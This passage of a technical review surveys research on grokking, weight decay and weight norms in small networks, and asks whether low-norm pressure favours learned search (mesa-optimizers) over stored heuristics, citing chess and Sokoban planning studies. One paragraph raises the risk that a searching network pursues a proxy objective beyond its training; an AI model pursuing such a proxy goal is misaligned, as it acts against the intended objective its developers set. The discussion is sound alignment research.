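To test the theory, Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. They isolated memorization by giving the training examples random labels, which leave no rule to learn. To isolate the general algorithm, they trained on large datasets and checked that the trigonometric pattern accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits. They then compared networks with similar logits. The memorizing networks' norm rose with the number of training examples, while the general networks' norm stayed the same. Both norms varied considerably between random seeds.

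The theory also predicts that a network can lose the general algorithm. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 questions until they answered every one correctly, then continued training on a small subset. If the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect, which they call ungrokking. The transition happened at about the same subset size for every strength of weight decay they tried, and the same was true for most of the other arithmetic and symmetry tasks they tested.

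Ungrokking is the best evidence for the theory. The networks already had an algorithm that fit the remaining data perfectly, and no new example contradicted it. Slow learning can't explain why they lost it, but the theory can, because memorizing the few remaining examples takes smaller weights. Ungrokking also shows that weight decay can work against the correct rule when there are few examples.

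Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits might coexist, giving mediocre test accuracy. Varma and colleagues looked for this semi-grokking in 200 runs, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050. At least six runs clearly ended this way, one of them at 83% test accuracy. Others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes over the data before generalizing fully. These results are weaker evidence for the theory, because it allows semi-grokking but doesn't require it. If the circuits shared no weights, the scaling rule for networks with two or more layers would favor putting all the norm into one of them.

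The critical dataset size also depends on where training starts. Networks trained from random weights needed about 2,000 examples to reach 70% test accuracy, whereas networks that started with the general algorithm kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues therefore call the concept of a critical dataset size oversimplified. At small dataset sizes, the networks that started with the general algorithm also ended with a lower training loss, so training from random weights had not found the best solution.

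These experiments also differ from the theory of R because they used AdamW, which doesn't minimize a squared-norm penalty. The measurements show that the general algorithm needs a smaller squared norm than memorizing on large datasets, but not that exactly this norm determined the outcome.

### Why the solution consists of waves

Many other weight settings also add correctly, so efficiency compared with memorizing doesn't explain why networks use waves. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, proved that waves give the largest margin in a simplified network. Its one hidden layer squares its inputs instead of applying a ReLU, and it has no biases. A neuron contributes

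(u_a + v_b)² · w,

where u_a and v_b are its weights for the two numbers and w is its list of outgoing weights, one for each answer. The margin on a question is the right logit minus the largest wrong one. Morwani and colleagues maximize the smallest margin over all p² questions while limiting the L₂,₃ norm, which is the cube root of the sum of the neurons' cubed lengths (a neuron's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights).

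If the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons (448 for p = 113), then in every solution to this problem, each neuron's weights contain a single frequency and every frequency occurs in at least one neuron.

Squaring makes waves useful here because (cos ωa + cos ωb)² contains the term 2 cos(ωa)cos(ωb), which equals cos(ω(a + b)) + cos(ω(a − b)). The algorithm needs the first term, and neurons with shifted waves can cancel the second. Using every frequency helps because it gives the wrong answers small logits. For the same logit on the right answer, the margin with all 56 frequencies is about 650 times as large as with one.

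The L₂,₃ norm matters for this last point. Multiplying all of a neuron's weights by s multiplies its output by s³, so the cubed length of its weight vector is proportional to its output. Dividing a contribution among several neurons therefore doesn't increase the norm. With the ordinary squared norm, a contribution of size a adds a penalty proportional to a^(2/3), so splitting it equally between two neurons raises the penalty by 26%. That favors fewer neurons and might also favor fewer frequencies. Transformers trained on the task do tend to use only some of the frequencies.

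The theorem also assumes that the training set contains every question, so there is nothing left to generalize to, and any network that fits the data has learned addition. The theorem shows which way of adding has the largest margin, but not when adding has a larger margin than memorizing.

### Moving along the zero-loss set

The efficiency argument compares solutions but doesn't describe the path between them. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) analyzes this path for networks that have fit their training data perfectly. Many settings of the weights have zero loss, and they usually form a curved surface. Close to this surface, the loss gradient is almost perpendicular to it, so the gradient keeps the weights near the surface while weight decay moves them along it in the direction that reduces the norm fastest.

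Musat's simplest example is a model with two weights, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, trained only on 1 + 1 = 2. Starting at (−1, 1), gradient descent quickly raises both weights by 1, to (0, 2), which fits the training data but gets most other sums wrong. Weight decay then moves the weights slowly along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 to its point of smallest norm, (1, 1), which adds any two numbers correctly. If the true rule were "twice the second number", weight decay would make the model worse, because it would move the weights away from the correct solution at (0, 2).

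*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proves a similar result, in which training fits the data in a fast phase and then reduces the norm of the weights in a slow one. Musat also simulated the slow phase for addition modulo 37, solving for the output layer at each step to keep the training loss at exactly zero. Test accuracy was at chance for the first 500 steps and perfect after about 2,000, and the network's representations of the numbers formed circles. Both analyses concern regression with very weak decay. In classification with cross-entropy, no finite weights give zero loss, so the zero-loss surface doesn't exist in the same form.

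### How long the delay lasts

If decay drives the slow phase, its strength should set the length of the delay. With step size η, decay λ and no other influence, each step multiplies the squared norm by (1 − ηλ)². Falling from V_mem, the squared norm after memorization, to V_gen, the squared norm of the general solution, then takes about

ln(V_mem / V_gen) / (2ηλ)

steps. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derive a law of this form, up to a constant factor, under simplifying assumptions such as a network that is nearly linear in its weights. In ten of their runs with p = 97, η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the squared norm typically fell from about 3,900 to 300. The formula above gives a delay of about 1,280 steps, and the average was 1,000. Across 293 runs in all, the delay was roughly inversely proportional to both λ and η.

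Truong and colleagues also claim that a delay can occur only if the norm falls. But their proof covers only delays that a falling norm causes, and a later experiment from the same group contradicts the broader claim. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) held the total weight norm constant by rescaling the weights after every step. The networks still grokked at whatever norm the experimenters chose. Holding the norm 10% higher roughly doubled the time they took to grok.

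This result fits the circuit-efficiency explanation better than the idea that a network groks once its norm is low enough. At a fixed total norm, a network can still lower its loss by moving norm from the memorizing circuit to one that produces larger logits for the same norm. The effect changed in a transformer with layer normalization, as expected when the scale of many weights no longer affects the function.

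### Which norm is small

A small norm leads to the right solution only if the norm suits the task. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (Kur, Rugina and colleagues, 2026) shows this for linear regression with far more features than observations. Few of the true coefficients are nonzero, for example about 70 in a million, with 1,000 observations. Kur and colleagues construct a family of norms that combine the l1 norm with the size of the largest coefficient. In the limit of large problems, solutions on both sides of a threshold fit the data exactly, but those on one side recover the true coefficients, while those on the other are no better than setting every coefficient to zero.

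Two slightly different penalties can produce the same perfect fit to the training data but opposite results on new data. Kur and colleagues also show that the late improvement in test error grows as the penalty gets closer to l1 and the target gets sparser. Modular addition may be a favorable case for weight decay because it is sparse, in that a few frequencies are enough to describe it.

### Grokking without weight decay

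Grokking can occur without weight decay. Power and colleagues observed this, and Varma and colleagues call their theory's reliance on decay its biggest limitation. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) argue that neither decay nor a falling weight norm is fundamental to grokking. They trained transformers on addition and subtraction modulo 107, using Adam without decay. The networks generalized while their weight norms kept rising, even when trained on only 20% of the possible questions.

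However, these networks had help from a teacher, a network that had already grokked the same operation modulo 113. They learned to match the teacher's output probabilities as well as the right answers. Without a teacher, networks trained with plain Adam on 30% of the questions didn't grok within 15,000 steps, whereas those with weight decay did. With 20% of the questions and no teacher, neither kind grokked within 30,000 steps. The experiment shows that networks can reach a general solution while their norm rises if they learn from a network that already has one. It provides little evidence about which algorithm a network would learn from the labels alone. A rising norm also doesn't refute circuit efficiency, which compares norms at equal logits, because logits can grow during training too.

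Other evidence against a special role for the squared norm doesn't depend on a teacher. Surveying the critics, Truong and colleagues cite experiments on handwritten digits and film reviews in which networks grokked without weight decay while their norms increased. They also cite work in which penalties favoring sparsity or low rank led to grokking, often while the squared norm grew. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) likewise concludes that the preference for a small squared norm isn't the only one that matters. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyzes a statistical model in which generalization can still be delayed without weight decay, but regularization determines whether the model can reach a given test accuracy.

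Another proposal is that networks grok when they find flat regions of the loss surface, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Harwani tested this with a training method that steers networks toward such regions. On addition modulo 113, all five one-layer transformers trained with weight decay grokked, but none of the five trained without regularization did. Those trained only with the flatness method didn't grok either, although it led to much flatter solutions. With both methods, networks grokked up to four times sooner than with decay alone. These results support decay as the cause of grokking in that setting, but Harwani notes that another optimizer can reach general solutions at much higher weight norms.

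### Learning while the loss stays flat

Test accuracy can rise during grokking even when the training loss doesn't fall, although Varma and colleagues describe grokking as a way to reduce that loss further after memorization. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained 20 ReLU networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31. Between steps 4,500 and 12,000, the networks classified every training example correctly and their training cross-entropy varied by less than 8%. Over the same period, test accuracy rose from zero to between 92% and 98%, and the share of hidden activity that depended only on a + b rose from about 2% to 12%. In ten one-block transformers with modulus 113, the training loss rose while test accuracy improved, typically by a third.

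These experiments used weight decay, so they don't show grokking without it. They also used normalized updates similar to Muon's. These updates have a fixed length however small the gradient is, so the weights can keep changing while the loss stays flat.

In one of Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's proofs, decay improves test accuracy by removing weights that the training data don't need, rather than by replacing one circuit with a more efficient one. The proof starts from specially constructed weights that include some neurons active only on test questions, where they produce wrong answers. These neurons don't affect the training loss, so decay shrinks them until the correct part of the network determines the answer. Test accuracy rises from zero to 100%, while the training loss hardly changes. The proof doesn't show that training from random weights ever reaches such a starting point.

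### Can margin maximization replace weight decay?

Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself favors efficient circuits, in addition to the effect of weight decay. The obvious candidate for this effect is margin maximization, the tendency of training without weight decay to move toward weights with a large margin relative to their norm. This would explain how grokking can occur while the norm rises, because the direction of the weights can improve as their norm grows. It would also explain why grokking usually takes longer without weight decay, since the margin can improve extremely slowly.

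The argument is plausible, but the theorems support only part of it. They guarantee only a candidate for the largest margin, and they don't cover squared loss. Morwani and colleagues' result doesn't show that, on part of the data, the general algorithm has a larger margin than memorizing. Most of these experiments also use Adam, which favors a large margin relative to the largest weight instead of the squared norm. Even that preference depends on how the step size changes during training, according to *Watch Your Step* (2026).

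Singh and colleagues also argue that decay helps mainly by limiting rounding errors. When the logits become very large, the computer can round the probability of the right answer to exactly 1, so the gradient vanishes and learning stops. Decay keeps the logits smaller. Rounding errors could explain why networks often fail to grok without decay, but not why networks with decay ungrok at a particular dataset size.

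Ungrokking would therefore be a good test of the margin argument. If margin maximization has the same effect as weight decay, a network that has learned to add should also return to memorizing when it continues training on too few examples without decay. With plain gradient descent, this should happen below about the same dataset size as with decay, though it could take far longer. With Adam, the size could be different, because an algorithm with a small squared norm may still need a few large weights.

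## General-purpose search or stored heuristics

For modular addition, a general algorithm needs a smaller weight norm than memorization once there are enough training examples. A similar comparison applies to networks that choose actions, which could either store many heuristics (rules of thumb that each suit some situations) or search for a plan that scores well on some objective. The difference matters because a network that searches can pursue its objective in situations that training never covered, even if that objective is only a proxy for the intended one.

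### The argument from compression

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, argues that pressure for simplicity favors learned algorithms that do their own optimizing, which it calls mesa-optimizers. For example, a list of every turn on the way out of a long and complicated maze has a long description, but a general procedure for solving mazes has a fairly short one. If training favors short descriptions strongly enough, it might therefore produce a procedure that solves any maze, even if only one maze was used in training.

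Hubinger and colleagues also give a toy model of why varied environments favor search. It measures effort in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates. Training has P bits to spend on N situations that each need a different policy. Building a search that contributes x bits in every situation takes f(x) of them, and training divides the rest among the situations, so each situation gets

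(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000 and a search that contributes 20 bits takes 500 of that to build. With 10 situations, each gets 70 bits with the search and 100 without it. With 100 situations, each gets 25 bits with the search and 10 without it. Each situation gets more bits with the search when there are more than 500/20 = 25 situations.

Neither argument mentions the size of the weights, though the paper counts parameter regularization, which includes weight decay, as a source of simplicity bias. But it also says that a penalty on running time should work against search, and it conjectures that the smallest circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer. In a feedforward network, a small norm probably corresponds more closely to a small circuit than to a short program, so if the conjecture is true, weight decay could discourage search there.

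### Short descriptions or small norms

Hubinger returned to the subject in *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), a post about double descent, in which test error rises as models become just large enough to fit their training data, then falls again as they grow further. Since all models beyond that point fit the data perfectly, Hubinger attributes the later improvement to a preference for simple solutions, which larger models satisfy better. If so, the pressure toward compressed policies, including mesa-optimizers, would persist as models grow. Rohin Shah replied in the comments that double descent may not be typical, and that powerful AI systems will probably be too small relative to their data to reach the point where error falls again.

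In a comment on the same post that bears more directly on weight decay, John Maxwell argued that L2 regularization makes a model smoother but doesn't shorten its description, while the case for mesa-optimizers depends on short descriptions. Maxwell also distinguished between a function that one could compress into a search and a network that runs the search. A network can compute the same outputs on its training data in some other way, in which case there is no reason to expect it to apply the general search method in a new situation.

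Search algorithms have short descriptions largely because they loop over the same few instructions, but a basic feedforward network needs a new copy of the weights for every repetition. Gradient descent also has to learn each copy separately, because a change to one doesn't carry over to the others. A transformer applies the same weights to every token, but in parallel, so no layer receives its own earlier output within a single pass.

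In 2022, Ivan Vendrov argued in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* that the compression argument ignores how much computation a search requires. Human programmers often want the shortest program that works, which is often a search. But training a network means adjusting a computation of fixed size, for example one with at most 50 consecutive steps. A search uses some of this computation, which the network could otherwise use for better heuristics. Vendrov thinks search might still do better on tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes.

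John Wentworth replied in *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022) that efficient search often starts by solving an easier version of the problem, and mostly doesn't work by listing plans and evaluating them. In a maze, for example, one can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit to choose which way to try first. The same method produces heuristics for many other problems, so a network wouldn't have to store them all.

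Wentworth also argues that search is recursive. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle consists of shorter routes, and a procedure that accepts any start and destination can find all of them. Wentworth expects training to favor one reusable procedure over many specialized ones because the single procedure takes fewer parameters. The remaining parameters are free to vary, so more settings of the weights implement the procedure, and training is more likely to find one of those settings.

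In the comments on Wentworth's post, Vendrov called the point about heuristics a strong argument, but replied that recursion favors search only in recurrent networks, which feed their output back through the same weights. Vendrov also argued that gradient descent with weight decay finds solutions that have a low L2 norm, rather than ones that have short descriptions. Lucius Bushnaq suggested that the two might be roughly equivalent. In Bushnaq's analysis, networks with fewer and smaller independent features lie in broader valleys of the loss, and a penalty on the weights should reduce the number of features. Bushnaq wasn't sure that this amounts to favoring short descriptions.

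Whether Vendrov or Bushnaq is right seems to depend on the architecture. Musat's theorem connects the smallest squared norm to the shortest program, but only for looped networks with fixed-precision weights.

### Counting the weights

A rough calculation shows how much the reuse of weights matters. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose each stored rule adds 10 to the sum of squared weights, and the weights for one step of a search add 500. Then n rules cost 10n. A search with k steps costs 500 · k in a feedforward network, which needs k copies of the step, but only 500 in a network that uses the same weights for every step. The search is therefore cheaper when

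- n > 50 · k in the feedforward network, and
- n > 50 in the network that reuses its weights.

| Steps in the search | Cost without reuse | Rules needed before search is cheaper | Cost with reuse | Rules needed before search is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 50 | 500 | 50 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 500,000 | 50,000 | 500 | 50 |

One stored rule can be good enough for many situations. If each rule is good enough for 100, weight decay favors a 20-step search in the feedforward network over stored rules only when there are more than 100,000 situations.

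Combining search with stored heuristics can incur a smaller weight penalty than using either alone. Suppose 100 rules about which plans to try first shorten the search from 20 steps to 4. In the feedforward network, the total penalty falls from 10,000 to 100 · 10 + 4 · 500 = 3,000. In the network that reuses its weights, it rises from 500 to 1,500, because the rules add 1,000 and the extra search steps added nothing to the penalty. Weight decay would then favor a short search guided by heuristics in the first network and a long search with few heuristics in the second.

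The weight norms required could be lower than these estimates. Stored rules may need less norm together than the sum of what each needs separately if they can share weights, which would move the crossover toward more rules, though the norm of memorizing networks did rise with the number of examples in the grokking experiments. A search may also have a shortcut, just as adding 20 once gives the same result as adding 1 twenty times.

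Even if a search has the smallest norm, gradient descent may not find it. Gradient descent works through small improvements, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that a search may bring no benefit until a large part of it is in place.

Language models also reuse their weights when they write out long chains of reasoning, so Vendrov's restriction to recurrent networks excludes fewer models than it did in 2022. But we don't need weight decay to explain why such models search in writing. Their training text contains many examples of people doing so, and reinforcement learning rewards the models for correct answers.

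### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The engine normally combines this network with a separate search program, but Jenner and colleagues examined the network alone, a 15-layer transformer that chooses a move in a single pass. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a weaker one doesn't.

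To find out which information the network uses, they replaced its activations on one square of the board with those from a slightly altered position. One unusually important square was where the player would move after the opponent's reply. Replacing its activations in the tenth layer reduced the odds of the correct first move, on average, by the equivalent of a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. For most other squares, the effect was much smaller. A probe, a simple model trained to read information from the activations, could also identify this square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

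In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that the network compares several lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues didn't test, and that it can process positions up to seven moves ahead, depending on the position. But this look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles whose solution the network seems to find and then discard, and concludes that learned preferences override the look-ahead.

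The network also appears to contain the duplication that an unrolled search requires. Jenner and colleagues found 22 attention heads that follow the moves of a knight, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, spread fairly evenly over the layers. An ordinary chess program could reuse one routine for each type of piece. Some of these heads probably do something simpler than a search step.

This version of Leela learned to imitate the results of a tree search that an earlier version had run, so its training directly favored looking ahead, whatever the weight norm.

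### Planning in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Several studies examine a type of recurrent agent that applies the same three layers three times before each move. The layers are convolutional, so the agent also reuses the same weights on every square of the board. It learned to play through reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of the game or a search program.

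Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to read from the agent's activations where it would move and push boxes. When they made the agent wait for five moves at the start of a level, its plans improved over the 15 extra passes through the same weights. By editing the activations, they also made the agent take a longer route than necessary in 56% to 99% of trials, depending on the layer and on whether they changed the agent's own route or a box's.

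Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism. Certain weights extend a planned path square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it, so an alternative can take over. If two paths conflict, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

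An experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues gives a rough idea of how the norm depends on plan length. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. With an output stage that accepts larger boards, it could solve a 40 × 40 level once they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, which made longer paths stable. This raises the squared norm of those weights by a factor of 1.96. In this case, a longer search needed larger weights, but not another copy of the weights for every step.

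Whether the agent searches depends partly on the definition. Taufeeque and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer. A year earlier, in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) had found that the agent represents its plan about 50 moves in advance. They looked for a representation of each plan's value but found none, so they concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. The later paper suggests that the strength of a path's activation has a similar role to such a value, although this strength doesn't reflect the per-move penalty the agent received in training.

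Reusing weights over time doesn't seem necessary for planning. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a residual network, which has separate weights for each layer.

None of these chess and Sokoban studies appears to have varied weight decay or compared the norm of a planning circuit with that of stored rules. They show that training can produce planning, but not that a small norm is the reason. The Sokoban agent of Taufeeque and colleagues trained on 900,000 levels, and its 1.29 million parameters may have been too few to store a separate solution for each. To test the role of the norm, one could train two versions of this agent at several strengths of weight decay, one sharing weights across its three passes and the other using separate weights for each pass. If the accounting above is right, planning should disappear at a weaker decay in the version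 with separate weights than in the version with shared weights.

### Collections of heuristics

Other networks rely on many narrow rules. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that large language models answer simple arithmetic questions with a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons respond to patterns in the numbers, such as an operand within a certain range, and raise the probability of answers that fit the pattern. Together they often produce the right answer, though none of them carries out the addition. The small transformers that learn modular addition instead use an algorithm that applies to every pair of numbers.

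In the same year, a group that included Adam Karvonen and Can Rager reported something similar for a transformer trained on Othello moves. The network works out the board state from many separate rules, each for a particular arrangement of discs. A short program would instead start from the opening position and update the board after every move. An Othello game can last 60 moves, and the network has only eight layers, so it can't make all those updates one after another in a single pass. Its limited depth could therefore explain the heuristics even if weight decay had no influence on them.

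## Tasks where the correct rule is not the low-norm solution

The rules for parity and counting seem simple to people, but a network can often fit the data in another way with a smaller weight norm.

### Parity along one direction

If each of d bits is written as 1 or −1, their parity is the product x₁x₂⋯x_d. Parity depends only on the sum of the bits, because flipping one bit changes the sum by 2 and reverses the parity. A sawtooth function of the sum can therefore compute parity by zigzagging between 1 and −1 as the sum goes from −d to d. This function varies in only one direction of the input space.

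With one hidden layer and a skip connection, the sawtooth's representation cost is its total change of slope along a direction of length one. Dividing the sum of the d inputs by √d gives the direction this length, so neighboring points are 2/√d apart and the slope alternates between √d and −√d. The slope changes by 2√d at each of d − 1 points, for a total of 2√d(d − 1), or about 2d^(3/2).

Choosing another direction doesn't lower the norm much. Ardeshir, Hsu and Sanford (2023), in *Intrinsic dimensionality and generalization properties of the R-norm inductive bias*, proved that any function of a single direction that stays within ½ of the parity on every input has an R-norm of at least d^(3/2)/(2√2).

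### Averaging many directions

A function that varies in many directions can have a lower norm. Let d be even, and let w be a vector of d signs. If w·x = 0, then x agrees with w in half of its entries, and all such inputs have the same parity. A tent function of w·x rises from 0 at −2 to 1 at 0 and falls back to 0 at 2. With the right sign, it gives the correct parity for these inputs and 0 for all others. It has three bends, and its norm is 2√d.

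Next, average the tents for all 2^d lists of signs. For any given input, a fraction q of the tents gives the right answer, where q is about 0.8/√d, and the rest give 0. The average is therefore q times the parity, and dividing it by q gives the parity exactly. This multiplies the cost by about 1.25√d, so the total is at most about 2.5d. (Ardeshir and colleagues use tents half as wide, which doubles the figure.)

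| Bits d | Cost of the sawtooth | Cost of the averaged tents (at most) | Different tents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57 | 26 | 512 |
| 20 | 170 | 51 | 524,288 |
| 100 | 1,980 | 251 | about 6 × 10²⁹ |

The sawtooth needs a sharp bend for nearly every possible sum, although most inputs have a sum within a few multiples of √d of zero. Averaging over many directions avoids the need for bends at extreme sums, because an input that is extreme in one direction is ordinary in many others. Ardeshir and colleagues also show that no function that approximates parity can have a norm below order d. A single ReLU neuron correlates so weakly with parity that even a root-mean-square error of ½ requires a norm of at least d/16.

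The exact average needs exponentially many neurons, whereas the sawtooth needs only about d. If a small constant error is acceptable, a random sample of directions is enough, which takes on the order of d^(3/2) neurons and keeps the norm on the order of d.

The parity result shows that the lowest-norm fit can vary in many directions even when a function of one direction fits perfectly. Researchers have often expected a low norm to select functions of few directions, since one-hidden-layer networks can represent many such functions with a small norm. Ardeshir and colleagues find a similar gap for a cosine wave with period ρ along a suitable direction. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a single-direction fit needs a norm on the order of √d/ρ², while an averaged one needs about √d/ρ, so averaging reduces the norm more when the function oscillates faster.

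### Parity from a sample

If the training data contain all 2^d inputs, the sawtooth and the averaged tents both give the right answer on every one. The penalty then affects how the network computes parity, but not its answers. With fewer examples, it can affect the answers too.

Someone who knows that the labels are the parity of some subset of d bits can find the subset from about d random examples by solving linear equations. The fit with the smallest norm needs many more examples. Ardeshir and colleagues prove that if the number of examples N grows more slowly than d²/√(log d), then with probability at least one half, every smallest-norm fit predicts about as badly as answering 0 each time. A network can fit the examples individually with a norm of at most 4N√(ln d)/d, which is smaller than the norm of any network that resembles parity.

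The smallest-norm fit can learn d-bit parity from on the order of d³ examples if its outputs are clipped to the range from −1 to 1. For 100 bits, ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs between 10,000 and a million examples instead of about 100. As in the grokking experiments, whether the correct rule has the smaller norm depends on the amount of data.

### A network built to count

A formal language is a set of strings that follow an exact rule. The language aⁿbⁿ, for example, consists of ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. To predict when such a string ends, a network that reads one symbol at a time has to count the a's and then count down as it reads the b's.

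In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir set the weights of such a network by hand. They used an LSTM, a recurrent network that multiplies its memory at every step by a number between 0 and 1, called the forget gate. A gate of 0.999 would leave only 37% of a count after 1,000 steps, so exact counting requires a gate of 1. The gate equals 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is a weighted sum of the gate's inputs plus a bias, so it approaches 1 only as z grows. Lan and colleagues therefore used weights and biases of 127 and 254, large enough for the gate to round to 1. The network was correct on every test string, up to n = 1,500.

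They also trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations. The network with the best validation loss was trained on strings with n up to 21 and was correct up to n = 72. At n = 73, its count had leaked enough that it accepted a string with one b too few. Its squared norm was roughly 400, compared with about 400,000 for the hand-built network.

The training loss can't make up for such a difference. Both networks had a cross-entropy of 0.358, because long strings are rare. Each additional pair of letters has a probability of only 0.7, so a string with n of 73 or more comes up about once in 200 billion strings.

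However, the hand-built network is far from the lowest-norm exact one, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it could be improved. In 32-bit arithmetic, the gates round to 1 at z = 18. Replacing 127 with 18 and 254 with 36 would reduce the squared norm to about 9,200 without changing the answers on the test strings. That is still more than 20 times the trained network's squared norm.

The penalties they compared were also very strong. The weakest multiplied the squared norm by 0.1, which adds about 40 to the trained network's loss of 0.358. A network with all weights at zero gives each of the three symbols a probability of one third, and has a loss of 1.1 and no penalty. At these strengths the global minimum is therefore close to a useless network, whatever norm the correct rule requires. In the region they searched around the hand-built network, the point with the lowest L2-penalized loss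 still had a test accuracy of 99.87%.

### Training from a perfect start

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, started the search from a network that already solved the task. They used six languages and recurrent networks in which every unit can have its own activation. In one experiment, a genetic algorithm repeatedly made random changes to the weights and biases and selected for lower penalized loss. The test loss is shown relative to the loss of the true probabilities:

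| Language | Squared norm at the start | Squared norm after L2 | Excess test loss, L2 | Excess, L1 | Excess, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 15.0 | 4.4 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 16.4 | 5.8 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Matched parentheses | 15.0 | 5.3 | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Matched parentheses and brackets | 35.1 | 29.4 | 11.2% | 2.8% | 19.5% |
| Nested additions | 54.7 | 17.7 | 5.1% | 0.4% | 21.3% |
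| Toy English | 61.0 | 19.6 | 39.3% | 12.7% | 38.4% |

With a penalty on description length instead, the excess never rose above 0.8%.

Most of the drift seems to be overfitting. The networks fit chance frequencies in the training sample, which brought their training loss below that of the true probabilities. L2 regularization didn't prevent this, but in five of the six languages the network ended closer to the optimum with it than without any penalty. For aⁿbⁿ, L2 removed 70% of the squared norm and raised the test loss by only 0.1%, so the starting network wasn't the lowest-norm network that performed well. But the small increase doesn't show that the network still counted exactly, because long strings contribute almost nothing to the test loss.

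Abudy and colleagues also ran gradient descent on three of the languages, starting from networks with smooth activations. L2 gave worse results than no penalty. Excess test loss rose to 2.1% for aⁿbⁿcⁿ, compared with 0.1% without a penalty, and to 4.4% for matched parentheses, compared with 1.0%. But the runs were short, and the squared norm fell by less than 4%, so the results show which way the penalty first moves the weights but not where training would end.

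Weight decay moves the weights at least a little, whatever rule the network computes. When a network fits the data as well as possible, the gradient of the loss is zero, so nothing opposes weight decay and the weights begin to shrink. The network must end up computing a different rule for the experiments to be evidence that weight decay disfavors the correct one.

### What makes a correct rule costly

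Sharp thresholds are one reason a correct rule can have a large norm. With one hidden layer, a ramp from 0 to 1 over a distance h has a penalty of 2/h, which grows as the ramp gets steeper. A network with step-function units can represent the threshold without large weights. In Abudy and colleagues' experiments, the starting network for aⁿbⁿ had a squared norm of 15 when step functions were available and 719 when all activations had to be smooth.

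Exactness is costly for a related reason. Once a string in aⁿbⁿ reaches its first b, every later symbol is certain, so the correct probabilities are 0 and 1. A network can only approach these by making the difference between its logits larger and larger. Suppose a single weight m sets this difference, so that training minimizes

ln(1 + e^(−m)) + λm².

With λ = 0.001, the best m is about 4.7 and the correct symbol gets a probability of 99.1%. Making λ a thousand times smaller raises m only to 10.7 and the probability to 99.998%. The remaining error is harmless if one just picks the most likely symbol, but in a counter, where every step builds on the last, small errors accumulate.

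Parity is hard to represent with small weights because it is so sensitive to its input. The average sensitivity of a function is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped, averaged over all inputs. For n bits, it is n for parity, on the order of √n for a majority vote, and 1 for a rule that copies the first bit. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) proves that for long inputs, a transformer with an average sensitivity near n needs large weights or very large scaling factors in its normalization layers. When Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on the parity of 25 bits, weight decay reduced the weight norm after the networks had learned the task, and the scaling factors grew exponentially. Normalization can thus let a network keep computing a sensitive rule with small weights.

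Whether weight decay favors the correct rule also depends on the data. An approximation that fails only on rare inputs, like the leaking counter, can have a much lower norm than the correct rule and only slightly higher training loss.

### The same rule in another architecture

The norm needed to represent a function depends on the architecture. *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues, 2024) describes functions for which this norm grows exponentially with the input dimension in networks with one hidden layer, but only polynomially in networks with two. The paper also shows that if norm-penalized networks with one hidden layer can learn a function from a reasonable number of examples, so can those with two.

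For parity, depth mainly reduces the number of neurons needed. If a and b are each 1 or −1, their product is |a + b| − 1, which two ReLUs can compute. Multiplying the bits in rounds of pairs, as the XOR circuit for parity does, gives a network with a total squared norm of 6(d − 1) when d is a power of two. The averaged tents have a similar total, about 5d, but for 64 bits they require 2⁶³ tents, while the deeper network uses 126 neurons.

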